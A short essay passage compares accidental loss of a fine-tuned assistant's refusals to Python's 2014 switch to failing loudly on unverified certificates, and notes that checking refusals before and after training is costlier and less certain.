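The analogy works better for accidental damage. The billing company doesn't want its assistant to start answering requests for malware, just as a Python developer in 2014 didn't want to send passwords to an impostor. Neither would notice the problem in normal use. Python's developers solved this by turning a silent failure into an error that the user could override. This was practical because checking a certificate takes almost no computing time and gives a clear result. Comparing a model's refusals before and after training would take longer and give a less certain result.
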